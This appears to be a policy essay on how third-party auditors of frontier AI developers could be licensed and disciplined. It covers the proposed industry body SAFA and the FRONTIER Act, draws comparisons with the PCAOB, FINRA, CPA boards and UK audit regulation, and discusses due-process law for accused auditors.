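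About a week later the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A longer account of that reporting in Chinese, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices. It would also set up a system for qualifying independent audit organizations and individual auditors.

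The companies had first wanted to work with the government. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

A working group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The companies had not approached everyone on the list, and some may have dropped out of consideration. If Barnes took the job and stayed at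 METR, she would advise a body that decides whether her own organization is qualified.

The group had not settled who could join SAFA or which models it would cover, and was debating whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but members of the working group doubted that it had the resources. 李 mentions no sanctions for auditors or developers and does not say who would pay. On September 28, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still described SAFA as something the companies were planning.

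The plan creates a conflict of interest because the developers would help decide who is qualified to audit them. Even in good faith, they could reasonably prefer auditors with strong security and experience inside large AI companies, and end up with a list made up of their former employees and partners. An auditor that SAFA turned down could lawfully keep working, but three of the most important clients in the field would have founded the body that rejected it. SAFA could therefore have nearly the power of a licensing authority without any legal basis for it. FINRA's members also have an interest in lenient rules, but the SEC supervises FINRA, and nobody would supervise SAFA.

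Two other industry efforts overlap with SAFA. Under the White House accord of September 29, the six signatories will "meet regularly" to establish safety standards, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* calls possibly the accord's most important provision. Meta signed it, even though Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The other effort is Appia, an initiative OpenAI supports. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can use to assess AI systems. Auditors could use these criteria in their work, but a separate body would have to judge auditors by them and impose discipline.

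### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for licensing frontier auditors is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with four other sponsors. By early September it had only been referred to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could join a larger package ready for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

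The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates two kinds of audit. For one, a "large" developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer is large if it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. The auditor doesn't need a license, and the rules for it closely resemble those in Illinois.

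The federal bill would also require "very large" developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. A developer is "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. IVOs would need a license under the bill, whereas California uses the same name for an optional status. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, advised by panels of experts on particular risks, would grant and revoke the licenses, with no separate board. Each developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it.

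To get a license, an applicant submits a plan describing the tests and methods it will use, how it will keep them up to date, how it will get developers to correct problems, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. A licensed IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Its lead official signs a certification that the report is accurate and complete, and that the IVO is qualified and free of conflicts of interest.

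This would give the government much more information than California's system, which starts with a complaint. The Under Secretary would regularly receive reports to compare, including descriptions of anything the developer withheld from the IVO. The signature would also make the simplest cases easier to prove, such as one against an official who certified that the IVO had no conflicts while holding shares in the developer.

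#### When an IVO must lose its license

The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a license:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from its plan so far that it could not do its job properly.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models that it verified do not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.
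- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It broke its other duties under the bill's rules for IVOs.

Most of these punish misconduct or serious failure, but an IVO could lose its license for obsolete methods without having done anything wrong. That is closer to letting an accreditation expire than to discipline, though clients who see that the government has revoked a license may not notice the difference. But the bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when "corrective action" is required, and those rules might give an IVO time to update its methods.

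The finding about unsafe models is the most troubling. An IVO can avoid it only by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. An auditor that worked carefully but missed the problem would not qualify for this exception, so the bill could put it out of business.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, sees this accountability for results as a strength. It wants verifiers to compete by improving their methods, and it wants the government to revoke a license when a verifier's work fails in practice. One advantage of the rule is that the Under Secretary would not have to settle which evaluation methods are best before acting against an IVO whose clients keep releasing dangerous models. But catastrophes are rare, so a bad IVO could go years without one and a good IVO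 could be unlucky. The exception also rewards an IVO for reporting every weakness it can imagine and recommending a fix for each, since any of these warnings might later save its license. Developers and officials would then have to work out which of, say, 200 warnings mattered.

The bill defines mitigation as "acceptable" if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One successful attack would not necessarily mean that a model had failed this test, so an Under Secretary who wanted to spare a careful IVO could decide that the model's benefits still outweighed its risk. That might produce a fairer result, but the Under Secretary would be judging the model's value to society, when the question should be whether the auditor did its job.

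Even Fathom wants changes that would give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Germer (2026) objects in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill gives some support to the concern about records because, like the Illinois law, it lets a large developer stop its annual auditor from taking notes or keeping copies. Security restrictions on an IVO, however, must be "narrowly tailored".

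Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would also move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. If federal rules replaced California's frontier law, the state's registry could lose most of the frontier audits it now seems to cover.

### Would the big companies control it?

Critics of the industry's plan fear that developers will write rules that suit themselves. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules. But it insists that government must set the standards and make them compulsory, because developers have weakened their own safety commitments over the past year. Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that he doubted companies would do enough unless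 the government stepped in.

The companies can reply that they asked for government involvement and did not get it. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules and supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, though not the whole bill. That is a fair defense of starting SAFA now, but not of leaving it in charge of auditors' qualifications. The companies could draft standards for testing and incident reports together and let someone else decide who may audit them.

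Brundage and colleagues try to prevent capture by giving the government final authority over standards and filling most of the board from outside. The FRONTIER Act relies on a government official and a test of independence from the AI industry. That test could be hard to apply, because an IVO may get most of its income from the few developers large enough to need one. If the Under Secretary read the test strictly, an organization staffed mostly by former lab employees might not qualify, even though few other people have the skills.

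Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. Under his approach, the developer would no longer choose its reviewer. The government would have to hire a large staff from a field with very few specialists, but the FRONTIER Act would also require officials who can tell a good IVO from a bad one.

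### Would small firms be shut out?

Other critics in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little part in writing its standards and could become subject to rules written by their competitors. 李 reported that SAFA was not expected to evaluate Meta or many open-model developers at first, but that its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

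*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, makes a similar case against the FRONTIER Act. It argues that if too few organizations qualify as IVOs, a new AI company could run out of money while it waits, and the shortage would protect established companies. It compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months.

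The bill's sponsors have a good answer on small developers. Representative Scott Franklin, one of them, stressed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill applies only to a handful of companies. A developer that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years can afford an IVO. Developers also would not have to hire one until a year after the government had licensed an IVO with room for a client. Even Amuse on X credits the sponsors with seeing the problem, since the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to study the market for assessors every year.

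Under the bill, an independent verification organization (IVO) would have to assess a developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards against several kinds of catastrophe, and report at least twice a year. A specialist as small as Apollo Research would find that difficult, while a large accounting or consulting firm could hire specialists and spread the cost. The bill lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, which apparently would not need its own license. The specialist would have to meet the IVO's rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality for that work, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment. Small evaluators could keep working this way, but a larger firm would decide how much time they got and what went into the final report.

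## Where does a professional body get the power to punish?

A body that disciplines AI auditors could get its power from a statute or from an agreement among private companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that lost its license could no longer lawfully do audits. If the developers' own standards body turned an auditor away, it could still work for any client willing to hire it. Accounting and securities have long experience with both kinds of power, and the stronger bodies in those fields tend to combine them.

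### The PCAOB

The PCAOB's power begins with a registration requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. A firm may not prepare, help to prepare, or issue an audit report on a listed company, or on a securities broker or dealer, unless it has registered with the PCAOB.

To register, a firm must agree to comply with any request from the board for testimony or documents, and must require its audit staff to agree to the same as a condition of employment. It must also disclose what each audit client paid it for auditing and for other work, how it controls the quality of its audits, and any pending proceedings against it over those audits. The board therefore knows about many of a firm's financial ties before anyone complains.

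PCAOB inspectors then examine a sample of the firm's audits, every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years if it audits fewer. The board sends its inspection reports to the SEC and state regulators, and federal law makes part of each report public. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, so the board can often get them fixed without bringing a disciplinary case.

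In an investigation, the board can require the firm and its audit staff to testify and hand over any relevant documents they hold, wherever they are based. It can only request cooperation from outsiders, including the audited company, but if they refuse, it can ask the SEC to issue a subpoena. According to the U.S. Code, the board can suspend or bar an auditor just for refusing to cooperate.

The subpoena would matter even more for frontier AI. A financial auditor normally keeps extensive working papers, but an AI auditor working under the Illinois law may keep no copies of the evidence. An investigator who could compel only the auditor to produce records might therefore find very little, because the developer would hold most of the evidence.

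The board's mildest sanctions are censure and compulsory training. It can also impose fines, limit the kinds of work a firm or person may do, suspend or revoke a firm's registration, and bar a person from working for any registered firm. The SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) puts the maximum fine per violation at $174,109 for a person and $3,482,201 for a firm. For intentional or reckless conduct, or repeated negligence, the limits rise to $1,305,824 and $26,116,495. These limits still apply because a government shutdown in late 2025 interrupted the price data the SEC uses to update them, as it explained in *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026).

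Suspensions, revocations, bars and limits on work require the same degree of fault as the higher fines. A firm could be fined more than $3 million for one careless audit, but it could not lose its registration for it. A similar rule for AI would protect a good evaluator who made a single mistake. But the disciplinary body would also have to prove recklessness or repeated negligence before it could stop a bad evaluator from working.

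The board can also punish a firm or a manager for failing to supervise someone who broke the rules. A manager has a defense if the firm had an adequate system for catching such violations, she did her part in it, and she had no reason to think others were ignoring it.

Someone the board has barred from auditing also needs permission to take an accounting or financial management job at a listed company or a broker. An employer that hires them without that permission also breaks the law if it knew or should have known about the bar. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover jobs in developers' safety and testing teams, since a barred evaluator would naturally look for work there.

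If an auditor doesn't pay a PCAOB fine, the SEC can issue an order affirming the sanction and, according to the Federal Register (2025), ask a federal court to enforce that order. The SEC can also bring its own case against a registered firm. But an appeal to the SEC normally puts the sanction on hold, so an auditor who appeals may keep working for some time.

None of these powers applies to AI auditors. In November 2026 the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five units. One is for "superintelligence", but *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units* (Umesh, 2026) describes the unit's subject as the use of superintelligence in audits of public companies. A body with strong powers also may not use them often. The PCAOB finalized 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and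 Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.

### FINRA

FINRA is a private nonprofit whose members agree to its rules when they join, but they have little choice about joining. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit observed in *John J. Fiero and Fiero Brothers, Inc. v. FINRA* (2011) that, in practice, every securities firm that deals with the public must be a member.

The Securities Exchange Act requires FINRA to discipline members who break securities law or its own rules. It can censure, fine, suspend or expel them, restrict their business, or impose any other fitting sanction, and the act sets no maximum fine. Members and their staff must supply documents and testimony when FINRA asks, or risk being barred from the industry. FINRA cannot subpoena outsiders, so it may need the SEC's help to get evidence from a non-member bank or client.

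The *Fiero* case exposed a gap in these powers. In 2000 a disciplinary panel of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), expelled John Fiero's firm, barred him from the industry, and fined him and the firm $1 million plus costs. They refused to pay, and the NASD sued in New York. The trial court awarded it more than $1.3 million, treating the fine as an ordinary contract debt because Fiero and his firm had agreed to the rules when they registered. New York's highest court reversed the decision in 2008, holding that only federal courts could hear the case.

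The dispute moved to federal court, where FINRA won at first and then lost on appeal. The Second Circuit found that Congress had explicitly let the SEC go to court for penalties but had given FINRA no such power. NASD had relied for decades on exclusion from the industry to make members pay, and apparently did not claim a right to sue until 1990, when it filed a rule announcing that it would sue to collect fines. The court held that this rule gave FINRA no authority to sue. It was a new substantive rule that needed public notice, comment and the SEC's approval, but NASD had put it into effect at once as a statement of existing policy. The court thought members had enough reason to pay without lawsuits, since FINRA could apply the "draconian sanction" of ending their right to deal with the public.

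That threat works on brokers who want to stay in business, but it could hardly work on Fiero and his firm because the panel had already thrown them out.

FINRA's fines may still be collectible through the SEC, which claims the power to have a court enforce SEC orders affirming FINRA's sanctions. Several other appeals courts have agreed. But Fiero and his firm never appealed to the SEC, so there was apparently no such order to enforce. If that is right, a broker who accepts his expulsion without appealing may be safer from debt collection than one who appeals and loses. A legislature that copies FINRA for AI could avoid this result by stating who may sue for unpaid fines.

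### State boards and the American Institute of CPAs

An American accountant answers first to a state board, which is a government agency. State law reserves audits of financial statements for licensed certified public accountants (CPAs), and the board that grants the license can take it away. The boards can generally subpoena clients as well as accountants for testimony and documents, and courts can enforce the subpoenas if someone refuses.

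The usual sanctions are a reprimand, probation, suspension or loss of the license, often with a fine or an order to pay the board's costs. Each state sets its own maximum fine. If an accountant doesn't pay, the state can collect the money as it does other debts, and the board may refuse to renew the license. Boards learn of some cases from the PCAOB, which must report its sanctions to the state boards that licensed the offender.

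Membership in the American Institute of CPAs, by contrast, is voluntary, and an accountant with a state license can practice without it. The institute's power comes from its by-laws, under which members agree to follow its code of conduct and cooperate with its investigations. It can require members to take further training, and it can admonish, suspend, or expel them. It cannot subpoena anyone, and it relies on the loss of membership rather than on fines.

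Still, the institute has influence because other bodies enforce its standards. Many state boards have adopted all or part of its code, so an accountant who breaks the code may lose a state license, which the institute does not grant. California's AI auditor registry also relies on the institute's standards. An association of AI evaluators could gain influence the same way, by first writing good rules and then leaving punishment to a regulator that adopts them.

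### Membership as a legal requirement in Britain

Britain makes private membership bodies part of the licensing system. Under the Companies Act 2006, only an auditor registered with a recognized supervisory body, such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, may carry out the audits that the law requires of companies. These bodies admit auditors, inspect much of their work and discipline them under the bodies' own rules. An auditor who loses registration can no longer legally sign these audits.

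The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) oversees the recognized bodies and directly inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. In those cases it can demand information from the audited company as well as the auditor. It can reprimand auditors, impose fines with no fixed maximum, and exclude them from this kind of work. An auditor that doesn't pay a fine risks losing its registration.

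A government could use this design for frontier AI without building a new licensing agency. For instance, it could recognize both an association of evaluators and an accountants' institute, and require developers to hire a member of either. Evaluators could then join whichever body was more lenient, so an overseer would have to compare how the two treated similar cases. The overseer would also need the power to take over a case when a body was reluctant to punish an important member. A field with a few hundred specialists may be too small for two bodies, each with its own inspectors and disciplinary panels.

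### Resigning before judgment

If a voluntary body's power comes from its members' agreement, a member can escape discipline by resigning as soon as the body asks about a complaint. An auditor who has resigned cannot be expelled, need not answer questions, and can tell clients that no panel ever found against her. Firms can do something similar by closing and reopening under another name with the same staff.

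One remedy is to write rules that still apply after a member leaves. Under FINRA's *Retention of Jurisdiction*, a person who leaves the industry can still face a complaint for two years, over earlier conduct or over refusing to give FINRA information during those two years. The same limit applies to firms that resign from FINRA. When a registered person leaves, the employer files a notice. If the employer amends the notice within the two years to reveal possible misconduct, the period starts again, so the person could face charges almost four years after leaving. According to a legal explainer on JD Supra, the charges need not concern the newly revealed conduct.

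Members agreed to this kind of rule after NASD put the two-year period to a vote in *Notice To Members 91-60* (1991), and it took effect in April 1992. An AI association could ask auditors to make the same promise when they join. But FINRA can also keep former members out of the industry, because they cannot return without its approval, while an expelled AI auditor might never want to come back.

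The association would then have to rely on contract law. The New York trial judge in the *Fiero* case thought that private membership organizations could fine members if their by-laws allowed it. Higher courts set the judgment aside on securities-law grounds that wouldn't apply to a purely voluntary association, so a small association of evaluators might find it easier to sue for a fine than FINRA does. It would need clear terms that still bound members after they resigned, and a court might refuse to enforce a fine that looked excessive. Asking each member for a deposit would avoid some of these problems.

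The association can more easily finish the case without the auditor and publish its finding, or at least announce that she resigned while under investigation. Clients, insurers and journalists can then draw their own conclusions. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has pointed out that the PCAOB, unlike the SEC, must keep its investigations confidential, the National Law Review reported. When an investigation is confidential, the firm can keep winning clients who don't know about it, which gives the firm a reason to prolong the case.

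Even bad publicity won't stop a developer that wants a lenient auditor, so something the developer needs has to depend on the auditor's membership. The British system creates this dependence by law. Government purchasers could create it by contract, buying AI systems only from developers whose auditors belong to an approved body. Insurers could refuse to cover a developer, or charge it more, unless a member in good standing had signed the audit. These conditions only work if they exclude auditors who resigned under investigation as well as those the body expelled.

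Access to developers' systems may be the strongest condition, because nobody can audit an unreleased model from outside. If the leading developers admitted only members of one association, expulsion would have much the same effect as losing a license. But developers would then be enforcing the discipline of their own auditors, and they could stop cooperating with the association if it approved an auditor they disliked. A joint refusal to deal with certain auditors could also raise antitrust problems. It would be safer for developers to promise a regulator or an insurer that they would give auditors access, and to let it decide which association's members qualify.

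### One hidden shareholding, three bodies

Suppose an audit firm reports that a developer's safeguards work well. The lead auditor who signed the report owns $400,000 of the developer's shares through a family trust. The firm's managing partner found out halfway through the audit, but left the shares out of the firm's disclosures because he didn't want to start again with another lead auditor. A junior colleague later reports both the auditor and the partner. The evidence is in the firm's emails, the trust's papers and the developer's list of shareholders.

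#### A statutory body

A body that oversaw AI auditors with the PCAOB's powers would order the firm to hand over its emails and the lead auditor to testify. If she refused to produce the trust's papers, claiming they were private, the body could bar her. It would ask the developer for its shareholder list and, if the developer declined, seek a subpoena from the supervising agency.

Both people knew about the shares, so the body could impose the heavier sanctions. It could bar them and revoke the firm's registration. At the PCAOB's current rates, it could also fine each person up to $1,305,824 and the firm up to $26,116,495 for each violation. If they didn't pay, the agency could ask a court to enforce its order affirming the fines.

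The outcome might be quite different if the managing partner hadn't known. Perhaps the firm asks its staff about their investments before every audit and checks some of the answers, but the lead auditor lied on the form. She would still face a bar. The managing partner would probably have a defense, since he ran a reasonable system and had no reason to suspect her. The firm would probably keep its registration too, unless the body treated her knowledge as the firm's own.

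#### A supervised private body

If the firm belonged to a body like FINRA, it and its staff would have to produce the same emails and testimony. The body could ask the developer for the shareholder list but could not compel the developer to provide it. The trust's papers might be enough without the list, but if the lead auditor had destroyed them, the body would need the supervising agency's help.

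If the law made membership compulsory, as it does for brokers, expulsion would end the firm's auditing business. The fines would be harder to collect. If courts followed *Fiero*, the body couldn't sue for them, and once it had expelled the firm it would have no further penalty to threaten. It might do better to suspend the firm and make payment a condition of its return. If the lead auditor resigned on the day she received the first letter, the body would still have two years to charge her and keep her from coming back.

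#### A voluntary association

A voluntary association would ask the firm for its emails. The firm could respond by leaving the association, and the lead auditor could resign the same afternoon. Without the emails or the trust's papers, the association would have little beyond the junior colleague's word, and might hesitate to publish an accusation on that basis. The developer was happy with the report and could hire the firm again next year.

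The association would be much stronger if it had planned for this. If the membership agreement required the firm to cooperate for two years after leaving, the association could ask a court to order the firm to hand over the emails. If the developer's insurance also required an audit by a member in good standing, the developer would have to find a new auditor even if it didn't mind the shares. The firm would then lose the client it had lied for, though the association still couldn't bar anyone from the field.

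### When the guilty firm is hard to replace

The firm with the hidden shares might also be one of three firms able to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Revoking its registration would remove a dishonest auditor, but it might also leave several developers without an auditor just as Illinois begins to require annual audits. If the two remaining firms were already busy, developers would have to wait or hire someone less capable, or regulators would have to excuse them from the requirement.

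Accounting had a similar problem on a larger scale. In 2002 prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents. The firm stopped auditing listed companies that year, which left four large international accounting firms instead of five. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, too late to revive the firm. Since Andersen's collapse, any authority that considered closing one of the remaining four has had to ask who would take on its clients.

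An audit firm that knows it is irreplaceable has less reason to fear revocation. Fines don't necessarily solve the problem. The PCAOB's highest fine for a single violation by a firm is small next to a giant accounting firm's revenue, but for an evaluator with 20 employees it comes to about $1.3 million per employee, which would close most such organizations just as revocation would.

Often the best answer is to remove the people responsible and keep the rest of the firm working. In the example, the body could bar the lead auditor and the managing partner, put an outside monitor in the firm, and require another specialist to countersign its reports for a year. It could also forbid the firm to take new clients. In 2004, an SEC administrative judge barred Ernst & Young from accepting new listed audit clients for six months because of its business dealings with its client PeopleSoft, a software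 company. If the body needs more time, it could delay a suspension until the firm has finished its current audits, except the one it lied about.

This won't work if the whole firm is corrupt. Someone else must then be ready to step in, most plausibly a government institute that already tests models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, couldn't take over every audit, but it might cover the most dangerous risks for a few months while staff who had done nothing wrong found jobs at other firms. Legislators could pay for this backup when they make audits compulsory. Without it, the disciplinary body will be under pressure to forgive whichever auditor developers depend on most.

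A developer that dislikes a strict auditor also has a motive to complain about it. In a market with three firms, even a short suspension could push the work to a more lenient competitor. The body would need to consider who was complaining and be slow to suspend anyone before testing the evidence.

### The five arrangements compared

| Body | Source of power | Who must join | Evidence it can compel | Heaviest sanctions and maximum fine | If a fine goes unpaid |
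|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Firms that audit listed companies, brokers or dealers | Firms and their staff directly; others through an SEC subpoena | Revocation or bar. Per violation: $174,109 (person) or $3,482,201 (firm); $1,305,824 or $26,116,495 for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct | The SEC can ask a federal court to enforce its order affirming the fine |
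| FINRA | Securities Exchange Act and members' agreement | In practice, all securities firms dealing with the public | Members and their staff only | Expulsion or bar; no maximum fine in the act | FINRA can exclude the member but cannot sue, under *Fiero*; the SEC may enforce its own orders |
| State accountancy board | State licensing law | CPAs and firms that audit financial statements | License holders and, generally, others by subpoena | Loss of license; maximum fine varies by state | The state can collect the debt; the board may refuse renewal |
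| American Institute of CPAs | By-laws | Nobody | Nothing by law; members agree to cooperate | Expulsion; relies on loss of membership, not fines | Does not normally arise |
| UK recognized bodies and FRC | Companies Act, related audit rules and membership rules | Auditors who carry out audits required by company law | Registered auditors; the FRC can also reach the companies audited in its own cases | Loss of the right to audit; no fixed maximum for FRC fines | The auditor risks losing its registration |

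## What hearing must an accused auditor get?

An auditor who could lose a credential will want to know the charge, see the evidence, and respond before an impartial decision-maker. In the United States, the Constitution guarantees this only against the government. A state agency must provide due process, meaning fair procedure, before it takes away a person's liberty or property. A private body usually owes only what a statute, its own rules or, in some states, judge-made law requires. No AI auditor appears to have been through a disciplinary case yet, so any claim about how courts would treat one must be inferred from cases about doctors, brokers, accountants and a horse trainer.

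### Does the Constitution bind the body?

California's Government Operations Agency, which will run the AI auditor registry, is part of the government. Courts treat a license as property if the state can revoke it only for cause, and they would probably treat registration the same way. The PCAOB is organized as a nonprofit corporation, but Congress created it and the SEC appoints its five members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted the parties' agreement that the board is part of the government for constitutional purposes.

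FINRA is in a different position. Jeffrey Stanley, whom it had accused of failing to supervise part of a securities firm's business, argued that its hearing officers could not be neutral because FINRA employs them, and he wanted a jury. A hearing officer ruled against him in FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026). FINRA was ruling on its own status, but the order relies on a long line of court decisions that reached the same result.

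Under the test in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law to further public objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. FINRA meets neither condition. A private body's decision can also count as the government's if officials coerced or significantly encouraged it, but the SEC normally has no role in a FINRA case until someone appeals.

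When a legislature sets up an overseer for AI auditors, its choice of who appoints the directors will help determine whether the auditors have a constitutional right to due process. Due process would probably apply to the nonprofit that Brundage and colleagues propose if the government permanently chose most of its board. It probably would not apply to SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The White House reportedly told the companies to agree on standards, but that is very different from pressing them to reject a particular auditor.

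Whether a disciplinary body counts as a state actor can matter before any hearing. If courts held FINRA to be a state actor, it might no longer be able to punish people for exercising their Fifth Amendment right to silence, according to Katten's *Recent DC Circuit Court of Appeals Case Brings FINRA to the Forefront*. For now, a broker who fears prosecution may have to choose between answering FINRA's questions and losing her career.

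Federal law requires FINRA and the PCAOB to bring specific charges, notify the accused, let them defend themselves, keep a record, and explain any sanction in writing. FINRA's rules also let the accused bring a lawyer, but nobody has to provide one.

### When a voluntary body must be fair

Courts often ask only whether a voluntary association followed its own rules and acted in good faith, but California goes further. In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), the state Supreme Court held that the society had to tell an applicant why it proposed to reject him and give him a fair chance to respond, because membership mattered greatly to an orthodontist's career. An exchange of letters could be enough, and the society didn't have to hold anything like a trial.

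The same court extended the idea in *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co.* (2000). The insurer had removed a doctor from its list of approved physicians under a contract that let it do so without giving a reason. The court held that, despite this clause, he had a right to fair procedure if he could show that the insurer was powerful enough for removal to significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practice in the area.

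OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so an auditor that SAFA rejected might rely on *Potvin*. It would argue that the founders control so much of the available work that an auditor left off their list cannot stay in business. A court might accept this, or it might think that a firm seeking contracts from a few large companies has little in common with a doctor losing access to his patients. Even if the auditor won, it would get only the reasons for its rejection and a chance to answer them, and developers could still decline to hire it.

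### What is due before registration is lost

Where the Constitution does apply, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure it requires. Eldridge had lost his disability benefits based on written medical evidence, before any hearing, and the Supreme Court held that a hearing afterward was enough. It weighed three things: how much the loss would hurt him; how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help; and the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards.

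Suppose California's agency wants to remove an evaluation firm with 20 employees from its registry. The firm could still do the model tests that the registry doesn't cover, but it might lose most of its income. A finding of dishonesty would also count against it in other states. The firm therefore has a strong interest in keeping its registration.

The risk of a mistake depends on the charge. If the firm has no record of a test that it claims to have run, letters and documents would probably settle the matter. If the charge depends on whether the lead auditor is lying or whether a test was done competently, the decision-maker needs to hear witnesses and let the firm question them. A hearing that lasts several days and includes experts is expensive, but the state would hold very few because there are so few auditors.

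A court would therefore probably require specific charges, access to the evidence, an oral hearing before removal for dishonesty or incompetence, and written reasons. AB 1405 provides for notice and a chance to contest. The agency could offer all of these protections under that provision, but it might try to satisfy it with an exchange of letters.

### Suspending an auditor before the hearing

Some auditors may be too dangerous to leave in place until a hearing. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in horse racing in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), after New York suspended trainer John Barchi for 15 days because a test found a drug in one of his horses. The Court allowed the suspension to start before a hearing because the state had a test result and a strong interest in honest racing. But it held that the state violated due process by not guaranteeing a prompt hearing afterward, since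 Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone considered his defense.

By the same reasoning, a public body could probably suspend an AI auditor at once if the firm's own files showed that it had invented results, or if it had leaked an unreleased model, provided that a hearing followed within days. A complaint that the auditor chose a weak test is a much weaker basis for immediate suspension, because there is no evidence as reliable as a positive drug test until experts have testified. A suspension of a few weeks could also ruin a firm whose only two clients are about to release new models.

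### Who can judge a competitor?

A small disciplinary body might use the same people to investigate and to judge. When Wisconsin's medical board did this, the accused doctor, Duane Larkin, argued that it could not fairly judge the results of its own investigation. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that combining the two jobs does not by itself violate the Constitution. Courts presume that officials are honest unless the accused shows actual bias or an intolerably high risk of it. A body for AI auditors would still be wise to separate the jobs, since auditors who think the result is fixed will have less reason to cooperate.

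Financial interest is a more serious problem. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's optometry board, which consisted entirely of optometrists in independent practice, brought charges against optometrists who worked for a company. Nearly half the optometrists in the state were company employees, and board members could expect to gain patients if the board drove them out. The Supreme Court upheld a lower court's finding that this interest disqualified the board.

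If only three firms can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, an employee of one firm who judged another would have much the same conflict of interest as the Alabama optometrists. A panelist from a developer might want to punish a strict auditor or protect a lenient one. A body that excluded everyone with such ties might have hardly any specialists left.

Not every panelist has to be a specialist in AI evaluation. A retired judge could preside over a panel that includes an experienced auditor from another field and a university virologist who doesn't sell audits. Specialists with ties to the parties could testify instead of advising the panel in private, so that both sides could question them. Staff from a government testing institute could also sit on the panel, unless they had worked on the model at issue. American law has a "rule of necessity" that lets a judge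 with a stake in a case decide it when nobody else can, but a professional body that used the rule routinely would struggle to persuade auditors that it was fair.

### From charge to court

*Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* (Ryan 2026) details the steps in FINRA and PCAOB cases, which are broadly similar. Ryan knows the procedure well as a former deputy chief of enforcement at FINRA, but he is not neutral about it. He now works for the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which is suing the PCAOB.

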